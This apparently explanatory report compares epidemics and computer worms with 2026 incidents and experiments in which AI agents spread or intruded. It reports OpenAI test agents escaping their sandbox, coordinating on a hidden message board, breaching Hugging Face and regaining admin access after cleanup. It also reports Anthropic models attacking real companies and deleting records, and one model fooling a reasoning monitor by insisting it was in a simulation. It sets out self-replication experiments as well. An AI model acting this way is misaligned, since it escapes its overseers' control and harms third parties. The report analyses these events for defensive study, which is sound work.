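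But computers need far higher coverage than people do. In the Code Red simulation described earlier, each infected machine infected another about every 20 minutes. If owners cleaned each machine a day after it was infected, it would infect 72 others before then, giving an R0 of 72. To stop such a worm in advance, owners would have to patch more than 98.6% (1 − 1/72) of the vulnerable machines. The equivalent figure for smallpox, with an R0 near 5, is 80%. Verizon's data suggest that strong programs patch about 35% of machines within a week, which would still leave R at 47.

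Some machines never get the patch, like the neglected ones on which Conficker survived. Kutscher describes spies who have hidden for nearly 400 days in routers and similar network equipment, which usually can't run ordinary security software. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't find out how such an intruder got in.

A patch can come too late, as smallpox vaccination usually did when given more than about four days after infection. If an attacker is already inside, the patch stops others from using the same flaw but doesn't remove the accounts or programs the intruder has left behind. For the most serious flaws that attackers have used, CISA therefore requires agencies to check for signs of a break-in as well as install the patch.

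Releasing a patch can also put unpatched machines at greater risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Vaccines have no such effect, and vaccinating some people usually protects their unvaccinated neighbors.

### AI on both sides

Verizon says that AI has cut the time defenders have to respond from months to hours, according to SecurityWeek. Verizon's own data are poor evidence for this, because they end before the surge in AI-assisted research on software flaws. Kutscher, writing about the same period, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became a direct result of AI, since most still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

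Other evidence from that time suggests AI was helping attackers do familiar things. Verizon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The blog jcmunera reports that the median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and that fewer than 1% were rated a high or critical risk.

The evidence from the summer of 2026 is stronger. Agents at OpenAI discovered several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that many companies use to store software packages. On 19 July they also adapted an attack on a recently published flaw to work on the machines they were running on. Nobody had asked them to attack those systems.

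The same discoveries helped defenders. OpenAI reported the first flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Three weeks later, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog, in the release notes for a new version, had credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

Finding more flaws makes everyone safer only if makers can patch them and owners can install the patches quickly enough. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programs that shut down because they received more reports than they could handle. Inside Privacy reports that CISA also linked its new deadlines to the number of flaws that AI is finding. If AI shortened a maker's work on a patch from a month to a day, an owner who takes 43 days to install it would still be exposed for those 43 days. Designing COVID-19 vaccines faster would likewise have helped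 little.

### Measuring incident response

When patching fails, people have to find the intruder and repair the damage. This involves four separate events. *Detection* is when someone notices the intrusion, and *attribution* is when investigators learn who or what carried it out. *Containment* is when the intruder can no longer do harm, and *disclosure* is when the people affected, or the public, hear about it.

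In the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days before detection, up from 11 days the year before but far below the 146 days that Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives for 2015. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. About half of the organizations discovered the intrusion themselves, and the rest learned of it from someone else. These cases were serious enough for Mandiant to investigate, so they may not be typical.

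Attackers now complete some steps almost instantly. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which then steals or encrypts the data. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the change to closer cooperation between the groups, which prepare the second group's tools in advance.

The main incidents of 2026 in which AI agents were the intruders have these dates:

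| Intrusion | Began | Detected | Attributed | Contained | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 13–16 July by Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 20–29 July at OpenAI | 16 July |
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | August | Unclear | 10 September, to the government |
| Three Anthropic evaluations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | When the runs ended | 30 July |
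| A fourth Anthropic evaluation | January | August | August | When the run ended | September |

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards switched off. It ran them as agents in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. Many agents received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat.

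*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked.

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Detection therefore took between two and five days, which was faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days. By 16 July, the company had also removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing passwords and keys.

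The response was still slow compared with the agents. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) counts 7,677 agent actions on Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds, then 3,892 on Sunday 12 July and 1,130 on Monday 13 July. If Hugging Face first noticed the agents on the Monday, they had already taken about 90% of the actions they would take from the Saturday onward.

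The attack also slowed for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. Hugging Face's response removed what the agents had left behind and may have prevented a second attack, but the case is weak evidence that such a response can stop an attack in progress.

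The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or data on its site. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which appear to relate to the tests they were trying to pass.

Identifying the intruder's owner took longer than detecting the intruder. Hugging Face knew it was an AI system but not whose. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate what seemed to be a separate problem on its own network. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen passwords and keys and realized they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

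### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The company's own technical report gives the dates:

- On 26 May agents reached the internet when they were not supposed to, and an internal team saw signs of this around the same time.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the agents and their message board but advised that the test did not need to stop.
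- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the company's copy of Artifactory. They shut it down, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw the agents had used.
- On 7 July the tests resumed, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

Automated detection worked reasonably well here. Its alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the people who responded correctly identified the cause. The failure was in deciding what to do. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Beijing's slow start against SARS was a similar failure.

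The last two dates also show roughly how quickly the agents adapted. OpenAI brought the rebuilt system online early on 6 July, and agents got past it about 47 hours later, using a different flaw that nobody had known about. Conficker's author took 38 days to release a version that could infect patched machines. But the agents had unusual advantages. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them with reduced safeguards, and had trained some of them during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. An AI running on a few stolen computers would have far fewer resources.

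Containment at OpenAI took more than a week. On 20 July staff shut down the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they reported that every use of the main model's family had stopped, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July staff found one more version still running. Stopping the agents was also not enough by itself, because on 19 July agents using a different model had found material left behind by earlier ones and used it to regain administrator control.

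Most of these dates come only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked at the company for six days in total and took no payment for their assessment, but they mainly studied the agents' behavior between 7 and 13 July and did not assess how OpenAI handled the incident.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked how the attack differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that the Morris worm copied itself, whereas neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators showed that these agents were spreading copies of themselves to new machines. OpenAI started every set of agents, including those that joined the attack on 10 and 11 July, so the number of agents depended on OpenAI. Behavior did spread between agents that were already running. Some persuaded others to help them, and more than 90% of those active on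 the message board during the attack joined in.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed for months

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took much longer to come to light. It happened on 18 June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it. Until then, the government could not check its systems for damage from the intrusion.

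Anthropic also found intrusions by its own models long after they happened. On 30 July it disclosed three, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, while gathering records for METR, the AI evaluation organization where two of the Hugging Face investigators work. All four occurred during tests of hacking skill that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because the tests were set up incorrectly.

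The incidents affected real systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Each run involved a single agent, with no sign that it tried to work with others or copy itself.

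No defender contained these intrusions while they were happening. Each run ended after roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered what the models had done by searching its own records, which made attribution easy. It quickly disclosed the first three incidents to the public but later withdrew part of its account. In July it had described the incidents mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

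Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million and found no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported another incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic plans to assess separately.

### Defending with AI

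Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it. One system picked out related security alerts. Other AI agents then analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events, doing in hours what would usually have taken days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. An organization that had not prepared for blocked requests could lose valuable time during an attack.

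AI companies are also using AI to watch their own agents. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning and its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Under new rules that address this, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. At their pace on 11 July, the agents could take about 320 actions in that hour.

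Anthropic tested several such monitors against its own incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior, but one that read the models' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept stating that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

Usually only the operator of a model can see its reasoning or switch it off. Hugging Face could do neither in July and had to rely on the traces the agents left on its own systems. Victims of an AI running on stolen computers would be in the same position, but without a company like OpenAI to shut it down.

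## Self-copying AI: what the experiments of 2025 and 2026 showed

Several research groups have tested whether AI agents can spread copies of themselves, and in 2026 some agents did. Nobody has shown that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so.

An AI agent is much larger than a classical worm. The Slammer worm fit in one packet of data. A full copy of an agent includes the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which take up many gigabytes. The copy also needs software to run the model, instructions, and a machine with a suitable processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Some experiments copied only the agent's program and left the model on another machine, so "copy" means different things in different studies.

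*RepliBench*, released in 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests four abilities an AI would need to spread by itself: getting hold of its own weights, installing itself on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping its access when people try to take it back. In 15 of the 20 families of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts can meet it.

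Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed an identity check, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic defenses or to set up copies that would keep running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the test, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AISI tested the tasks separately, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could carry out all of them in sequence.

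### Breaking in and leaving a working copy

Agents could already copy themselves to a machine if they had access to it. In one experiment with an open-weight model, this worked 70% of the time. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research also required agents to break in. They gave each agent a target server with one easily exploited flaw. The agent had to get in, copy a model and its software onto the server, and get the new copy to answer questions.

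| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
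| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The number at the end of each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Anyone can download the Qwen models. Claude and GPT run on their makers' computers, and the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it copied Qwen, not itself. An outbreak that Claude started this way would consist of copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded against the same server only 19% of the time.

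Refusals are unlikely to stop someone who wants to build an AI worm. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that nobody has found a robust way to build safeguards into an open-weight model. The figures without refusals are therefore the better guide to deliberate misuse.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves in turn. Successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts against a second target and 6% against a third. With only one try at each step, the chance of completing all three would be about 1 in 1,000 (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), but a program can keep trying. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce another, so R would exceed 1 if each copy could make more than 17 attempts before somebody stopped it.

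In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then to Finland, then to India. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the test. They had given every target an easily exploited flaw and a powerful GPU, and made sure each copy could find the next target. A worm on the open internet would have to search for such machines.

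### A week on a network of 33 machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an AI worm choose among many targets. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices. Every machine had at least one flaw common in company networks. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

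On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper also reports control of 73.8% of the network, a figure that apparently comes from dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 flaws.

Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. In most of the failures, the model had picked a reasonable approach but made mistakes in the code. The worm compensated by trying again, often from a different copy. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, five attempts per machine would take about 94% of the machines. The worm fell well short of that in a week, probably because some machines were much harder to take over than others.

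Most of the copies did not contain a model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and copies on the others had to send their queries to a model elsewhere. In the seven-day runs of the main experiment, even the copies on those five machines used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied, so the worm did not have to rely on stolen computing power. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured GPU machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Their description of the worm as self-sustaining therefore combines results from two experiments.

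The number of copies also grew roughly linearly, not exponentially as in the early phase of an epidemic. The worm reached half the network after about five days and then slowed. A network of 33 machines may be too small for exponential growth to show, because the copies soon run short of easy targets. The experiment can't show how fast the same worm would spread among thousands of vulnerable machines.

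### Running on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which examined whether an AI worm could run on household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers ran Gemma4-26B, a model of about 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 100-word answer would take about six minutes.

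In a second test, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. In a third, an agent had to spread through eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large to run on the devices, so it worked from a separate server and installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one.

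No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed it, and these were presumably proprietary. Anthropic showed that a large model can install a small one on weak devices and that a small model can do some of the work itself, but it did not show a small model copying itself from one cheap device to the next.

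Small models could do many of the steps but made too many mistakes to finish the whole sequence. Even rare mistakes add up over a long task, so a modest improvement in reliability could greatly increase how often a model finishes. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

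Anthropic projected that models of around 30 billion parameters could become capable enough by the end of 2026. It based this on past gains in general AI ability, which may not carry over to this task. Qwen3.6-27B had already copied itself in a third of Air and colleagues' attempts. That result doesn't contradict the projection, because the target had a powerful GPU and one copy was enough for success. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models by running them without good supporting software. The missing capability may depend on that software as much as on the next generation of models.

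In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized "vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was no security crisis. He is right that TV boxes do not pose such a crisis at present. Anthropic estimated that two million of them, about the size of the largest recent botnet of this kind, would have the combined power of roughly 40 H100 GPUs. That is one H100 for every 50,000 boxes, and Air and colleagues needed two H100s to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B.

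Anthropic's commercial interests are a reason to be cautious about its forecast, but they can't explain the results of Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at universities. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that Anthropic's findings matched other recent work but that nobody had independently verified them. He thinks the bigger threat for now is people who use AI to improve their own attacks.

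Michael Bailey, who teaches at Georgia Tech and has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that breaking into Anthropic's simulated devices was trivial and that "self-replicating" was a misleading name for what happened. A worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas an AI botnet would more likely put a small program on most devices, controlled by a model running elsewhere.

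A device with only the small program is of little use to the worm if defenders cut it off from every working model. Losing one box could also stop a group of 15 TV boxes that share a model, until the worm replaced it. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to switch to another GPU machine when one became unavailable, so defenders would have to find most of these machines. Bailey nevertheless expects self-replicating models to appear, and Canal said he would have started worrying seriously around the summer of 2027.

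### Adapting to new targets

A classical worm could exploit only the flaws its author had programmed it to use. To test whether their worm could exploit others, Guan and colleagues set up three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. Its model had not changed, but the worm could look up public information about the flaws.

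This is the most direct experimental evidence for the objection that an AI could find new ways to spread by reasoning, but the worm did not discover these flaws itself, and it had public instructions for exploiting at least two of them. Guan and colleagues also write that such a worm could start using a new flaw within hours of its publication, but their experiment tested whether the worm could use the information, not how soon usable information would be available. OpenAI's agents did find previously unknown flaws in July 2026, using far more computing power.

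The worm also rewrote parts of its own program several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get around a security control, although nobody had told it to improve the program. The researchers could then no longer trust its records of where it had spread, so they checked each machine directly.

Anthropic found that giving new copies a record of their predecessors' work raised their success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to the article *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Unlike a virus, which can pass on only its genes, these copies could pass on what they had learned.

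Bailey doubts that this matters much. He argues that some existing worms change both their appearance and their behavior, and that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same, which Anthropic did not attempt. But Guan and colleagues' worm changed its methods without retraining, though retraining would probably be necessary for a lasting gain in general ability. Bailey argues more convincingly that an AI worm could automate the work of adapting to new types of processor. The Mirai botnet of 2016 already ran on many kinds of devices, but people had to adapt it to each new type. Automating that work would make attacks cheaper, even if they were of a familiar kind.

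### How long a copy takes

The studies give these copying times:

| Test | Time per copy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B with a GPU on each target | About 54 minutes | Three successful copies in one run |
| Guan and colleagues, network of 33 machines | About 1.4 days per generation | Longest chains averaged 5.1 generations in 7 days |
| Anthropic, Qwen3.5-9B at TV-box speed | 28 to 51 hours | Estimate for setting up the model |
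| Anthropic, Gemma4-26B at TV-box speed | 71 to 150 hours | Estimate for setting up the model |

The 54-minute figure comes from a run in which every step worked. If only a third of attempts succeed and failures take just as long, a new copy takes about 2.7 hours on average, not counting the time needed to find a suitable victim.

The figure of 1.4 days could be too low or too high. The longest chain in each run consists of copies that spread unusually fast, so the typical copy may have taken longer to produce another. But if a chain reached its full length before the week ended, its steps were shorter than the average suggests. Guan and colleagues caution that their shared GPUs may have made the worm look faster than it would be with a single machine running its model.

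Anthropic's estimates cover only setup. At 0.39 tokens a second, 71 to 150 hours is enough for about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, so most of the delay comes from how slowly the boxes run the model. Faster devices would shorten the delay even if the AI did not improve.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years" even at 28 hours each. But the copies would share that work, so slow copying alone would not keep an AI worm small. If each copy made another every 28 hours, one would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. At 51 hours, it would take about 45 days. These figures are optimistic for the worm because they assume that every attempt succeeds, new victims are always easy to find, and no one interferes.

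### Networks without defenders

None of the three 2026 studies included active defenders. Guan and colleagues used no antivirus, active firewalls or other defensive software, and every machine could reach every other machine. Air and colleagues' targets had no defensive layers. Anthropic did not test real-world security controls, according to Tom's Hardware. RepliBench had included some fixed obstacles, such as encrypted weights, but no one to notice and respond to an attack.

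The experiments therefore provide estimates of copying time and some evidence about adaptation, but no evidence about response delay or whether defenders could bring R below 1.

Guan and colleagues' network also favored the worm because every machine on it had a flaw. If only one in ten did, and the worm spent as long on secure machines as on vulnerable ones, each success would take about ten times as long, and a generation would last about two weeks instead of 1.4 days. In practice, the worm might learn to give up on secure machines sooner.

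The experimental worm was easier to stop than a criminal's version might be, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding. It left recognizable traces, including repeated use of the same stolen passwords. A worm that can reason could also try to avoid detection. But TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that hiding would slow the worm down, because sending gigabytes of weights to each new device creates traffic that defenders can see.

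The remaining copies of the worm could reinfect cleaned machines, as with a disease that leaves no immunity, unless the owners also fixed the weakness that let the worm in. No single patch would protect the whole network, because the worm used many kinds of weakness, including bad passwords and faulty settings. Guan and colleagues recommend limiting which machines can communicate with each other and using AI to find weaknesses before a worm does.

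The likelihood of a real outbreak is unknown. According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic's position as of October 2026 was that no fully autonomous self-replicating AI existed yet. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the chance of AI models spreading by themselves was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

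Anthropic's proposals for containing an AI worm include quarantine by internet providers, much like the kind Schneier's readers debated in 2010. Engadget reports that this kind of quarantine worked very well against Mirai. Schneier's first condition is that infected devices can be recognized. That should be fairly easy if a device is receiving a whole model, but harder if it only exchanges short messages with a model elsewhere.

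## The speed of spread and response across the cases

Response times are usually available for the outbreaks of disease and computer worms but not for the AI experiments. The table measures each delay from the start of spread where that date is known, and a dash means that no usable figure exists.

| Replicator | Copying time | Detection | First effective measure | Control | Adapted to the defense? |
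|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | 8.4 days per generation | About 2 weeks | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks | No |
| SARS, Beijing, 2003 | 8.4 days per generation | — | About 7 weeks after the first identified case | About 3 months | No |
| COVID-19, Wuhan, 2020 | 5 days per generation | A few weeks | About 6 weeks | Cases low in China by March, never controlled worldwide | Not in the first months |
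| Omicron, 2021–22 | Doubled every 2 to 3 days | A few weeks | About 9 months for a matched booster | Never | Yes, it evaded existing immunity |
| Smallpox, 1967–77 | 16 days per generation | Varied | — | Weeks or months per outbreak, ten years in all | No |
| Ebola, Congo, 2026 | Doubled about monthly | At least 2 weeks | — | Not by late November | No, but no proven vaccine matched it |
| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled every 26 to 37 minutes | Same day | Hours, with little effect | Stopped itself after 14 hours | No |
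| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Within an hour | None in time | Ran out of machines in 10 minutes | No |
| Conficker, 2008 | Doubled in under 3 hours | About a day | Within 6 weeks | Never complete | Yes, its author changed it |
| WannaCry, 2017 | — | Within hours | About 7 hours | Mostly the same day | People released new versions within days |
| Guan and colleagues' AI worm, 2026 | 1.4 days per generation | — | — | — | Varied its approach, but faced no defenders |
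| Air and colleagues' chain of copies, 2026 | 54 minutes per copy | — | — | — | Met a different kind of flaw on each target, but no defenders |

Defenders responded to the worms much faster than health authorities responded to diseases. Many networks blocked Slammer within an hour, while Singapore took about 15 days to recognize SARS. Slammer still got much further ahead of its defenders than SARS did, because it copied itself so quickly.

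### Generations before a response

Dividing the response delay by the generation time gives the number of generations a replicator has before anything slows it.

Singapore's first SARS patient fell ill on 25 February 2003, and doctors recognized the outbreak 15 days later, on 12 March. Patients there fell ill an average of 8.4 days after the person who infected them, so SARS had time to spread for about 1.8 generations (15 ÷ 8.4). If each patient infected an average of three others (an R of 3), cases would have grown about sevenfold. This assumes that control measures began to work on the day of recognition, the earliest they could have.

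Slammer's generation time has to be estimated from its growth rate. If the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, each machine infects another about every 12 seconds (8.5 ÷ ln 2), which allows about 290 generations in an hour. The worm ran out of machines to infect long before 290 generations had passed, so the figure only measures how late the filters were.

The response delay for Guan and colleagues' worm has to be hypothetical. If defenders had acted after five days, the longest that Hugging Face may have taken to notice the agents in its systems, the worm would have had time for about 3.6 generations at 1.4 days each.

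| Replicator | Response delay | Generation time | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore | 15 days | 8.4 days | 1.8 |
| SARS, Beijing | About 7 weeks | 8.4 days | 6 |
| COVID-19, Wuhan | About 6 weeks | 5 days | 8 |
| Omicron, to the first matched booster | 262 days | About 5 days | 52 |
| Code Red, to a filter at one university | 6.5 hours | About 37 minutes | 10 |
| Conficker | Up to 6 weeks | About 4 hours | 230 |
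| Slammer | 1 hour | 12 seconds | 290 |
| Guan and colleagues' AI worm | 5 days (hypothetical) | 1.4 days | 3.6 |
| Air and colleagues' chain of copies | 5 days (hypothetical) | 54 minutes to 2.7 hours | 44 to 133 |

The figure for Wuhan is rough because it assumes that the virus spread for three weeks before officials noticed it, and because the generation time is uncertain. *Estimating the generation interval for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* gives an average of 5.2 days for early cases in Singapore but 3.95 days in Tianjin, China. At the Tianjin average, the virus went through about 11 generations instead of 8.

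SARS and the Slammer worm grew by similar factors per generation. Without control, SARS cases roughly tripled in 8.4 days, and the number of machines infected with Slammer grew about 2.7-fold in 12 seconds. The SARS growth rate is consistent with an estimate that starting control a week later in 2003 would have nearly tripled the size of the outbreaks outside mainland China and lengthened them by about four weeks.

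The two AI experiments lead to very different conclusions about how much time defenders would have. For the worm, which took 1.4 days per generation, a five-day delay looks no worse than Beijing's delay in responding to SARS, but by then the worm had already copied itself to half of its small network. At the pace of Air and colleagues' chain, the same delay would be closer to the delay in responding to Slammer, though the chain had unusually easy targets.

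The delay in dealing with each new case can also be measured in generations. SARS patients in Hong Kong reached hospital a little over half a generation after their first symptoms. In the example of Ana and Ben, a contact tracer who took four days reached Ben after about nine-tenths of a generation, too late to prevent much of his transmission. Defenders who rely on finding cases one by one therefore have to deal with most of them in well under a generation, which was possible with SARS but not with Slammer.

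### Why R and the growth rate can mislead

Epidemiologists often judge how hard an outbreak will be to control from R or from its growth rate, but neither measures how much transmission happens before anyone can respond. By either measure, COVID-19 should have been no harder to contain than SARS. Its early cases grew about as fast, and because its generation time was shorter, that growth implies an R of only 2, compared with about 3 for SARS.

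Parag, in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?*, argues that R and the growth rate are reliable guides only if measures take effect without delay and do not change the timing of infections. He describes an epidemic as a loop in which past infections produce new ones:

i(t) = m(t) + R ∫ i(τ) w(t − τ) dτ.

Here i(t) is the number of new infections at time t, m(t) is the number that arrive from elsewhere, and w is the chance that transmission happens a given time after infection. The integral adds up the contribution of every earlier infection. A control measure reduces how many new infections the earlier ones cause, but it may also act late or make the remaining transmission happen sooner. Isolation made COVID-19 transmission happen sooner after infection, because isolated patients could infect others only in the first days of their illness.

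Parag therefore measures an outbreak's controllability with two safety margins. The *gain margin* is the factor by which infections could increase in each round of transmission before a shrinking outbreak began to grow again. The *delay margin* is how much later the response could come before that happened. If a measure instantly removes a fixed share of infections and changes nothing else, the gain margin is 1/R and the delay margin isn't needed.

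In one of his examples, R0 is 4 and a measure prevents seven-eighths of infections. This leaves R at 0.5, so R could double before the outbreak grew again. But when the measure also changes the timing of infections, the delay margin can be as short as 4.2 days. With a delay of 3.5 days, infections swing up and down and come close to growing out of control.

That example assumes a formula for how a measure changes the timing, and Parag acknowledges that nobody yet knows which formulas are realistic. His result on late detection is easier to relate to real outbreaks. He starts with an R0 of 2 and a measure that would lower R to 0.5 if it took effect immediately. If defenders take about four days or longer, on average, to notice infections, the measure no longer controls the outbreak.

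Parag's margins come from simulations rather than real outbreaks. Parlangeli (2024) quotes the mathematician Alfio Quarteroni, who called the approach potentially crucial for comparing measures but wanted to see it validated on a real epidemic. The comparison of SARS with COVID-19 at least supports the main point, that any estimate of whether a response can contain the spread should account for delay.

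### Three meanings of "under control"

Whether defenders succeeded also depends on what they were trying to do. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), give three definitions that governments have used:

- *Local elimination* means that transmission stops within a given area. New Zealand and Australia pursued this against COVID-19.
- *Prevention of growth* means keeping R below 1. Britain chose this goal for mpox in 2022 and 2023, because it thought elimination was impossible in that time.
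- *Manageable impact* means keeping severe cases below a chosen limit. Many countries imposed lockdowns in 2020 so that hospitals would not run out of beds.

SARS and smallpox meet the strictest definition of control. COVID-19 meets only the last definition, and only in populations where immunity has made severe illness uncommon. Conficker was under control in much the same sense, because it survived on millions of machines but defenders kept its author from using most of them. Slammer doesn't meet any of the definitions in a useful way. Its spread stopped, but Thompson and colleagues distinguish an outbreak that ends by itself from one that people bring under control.

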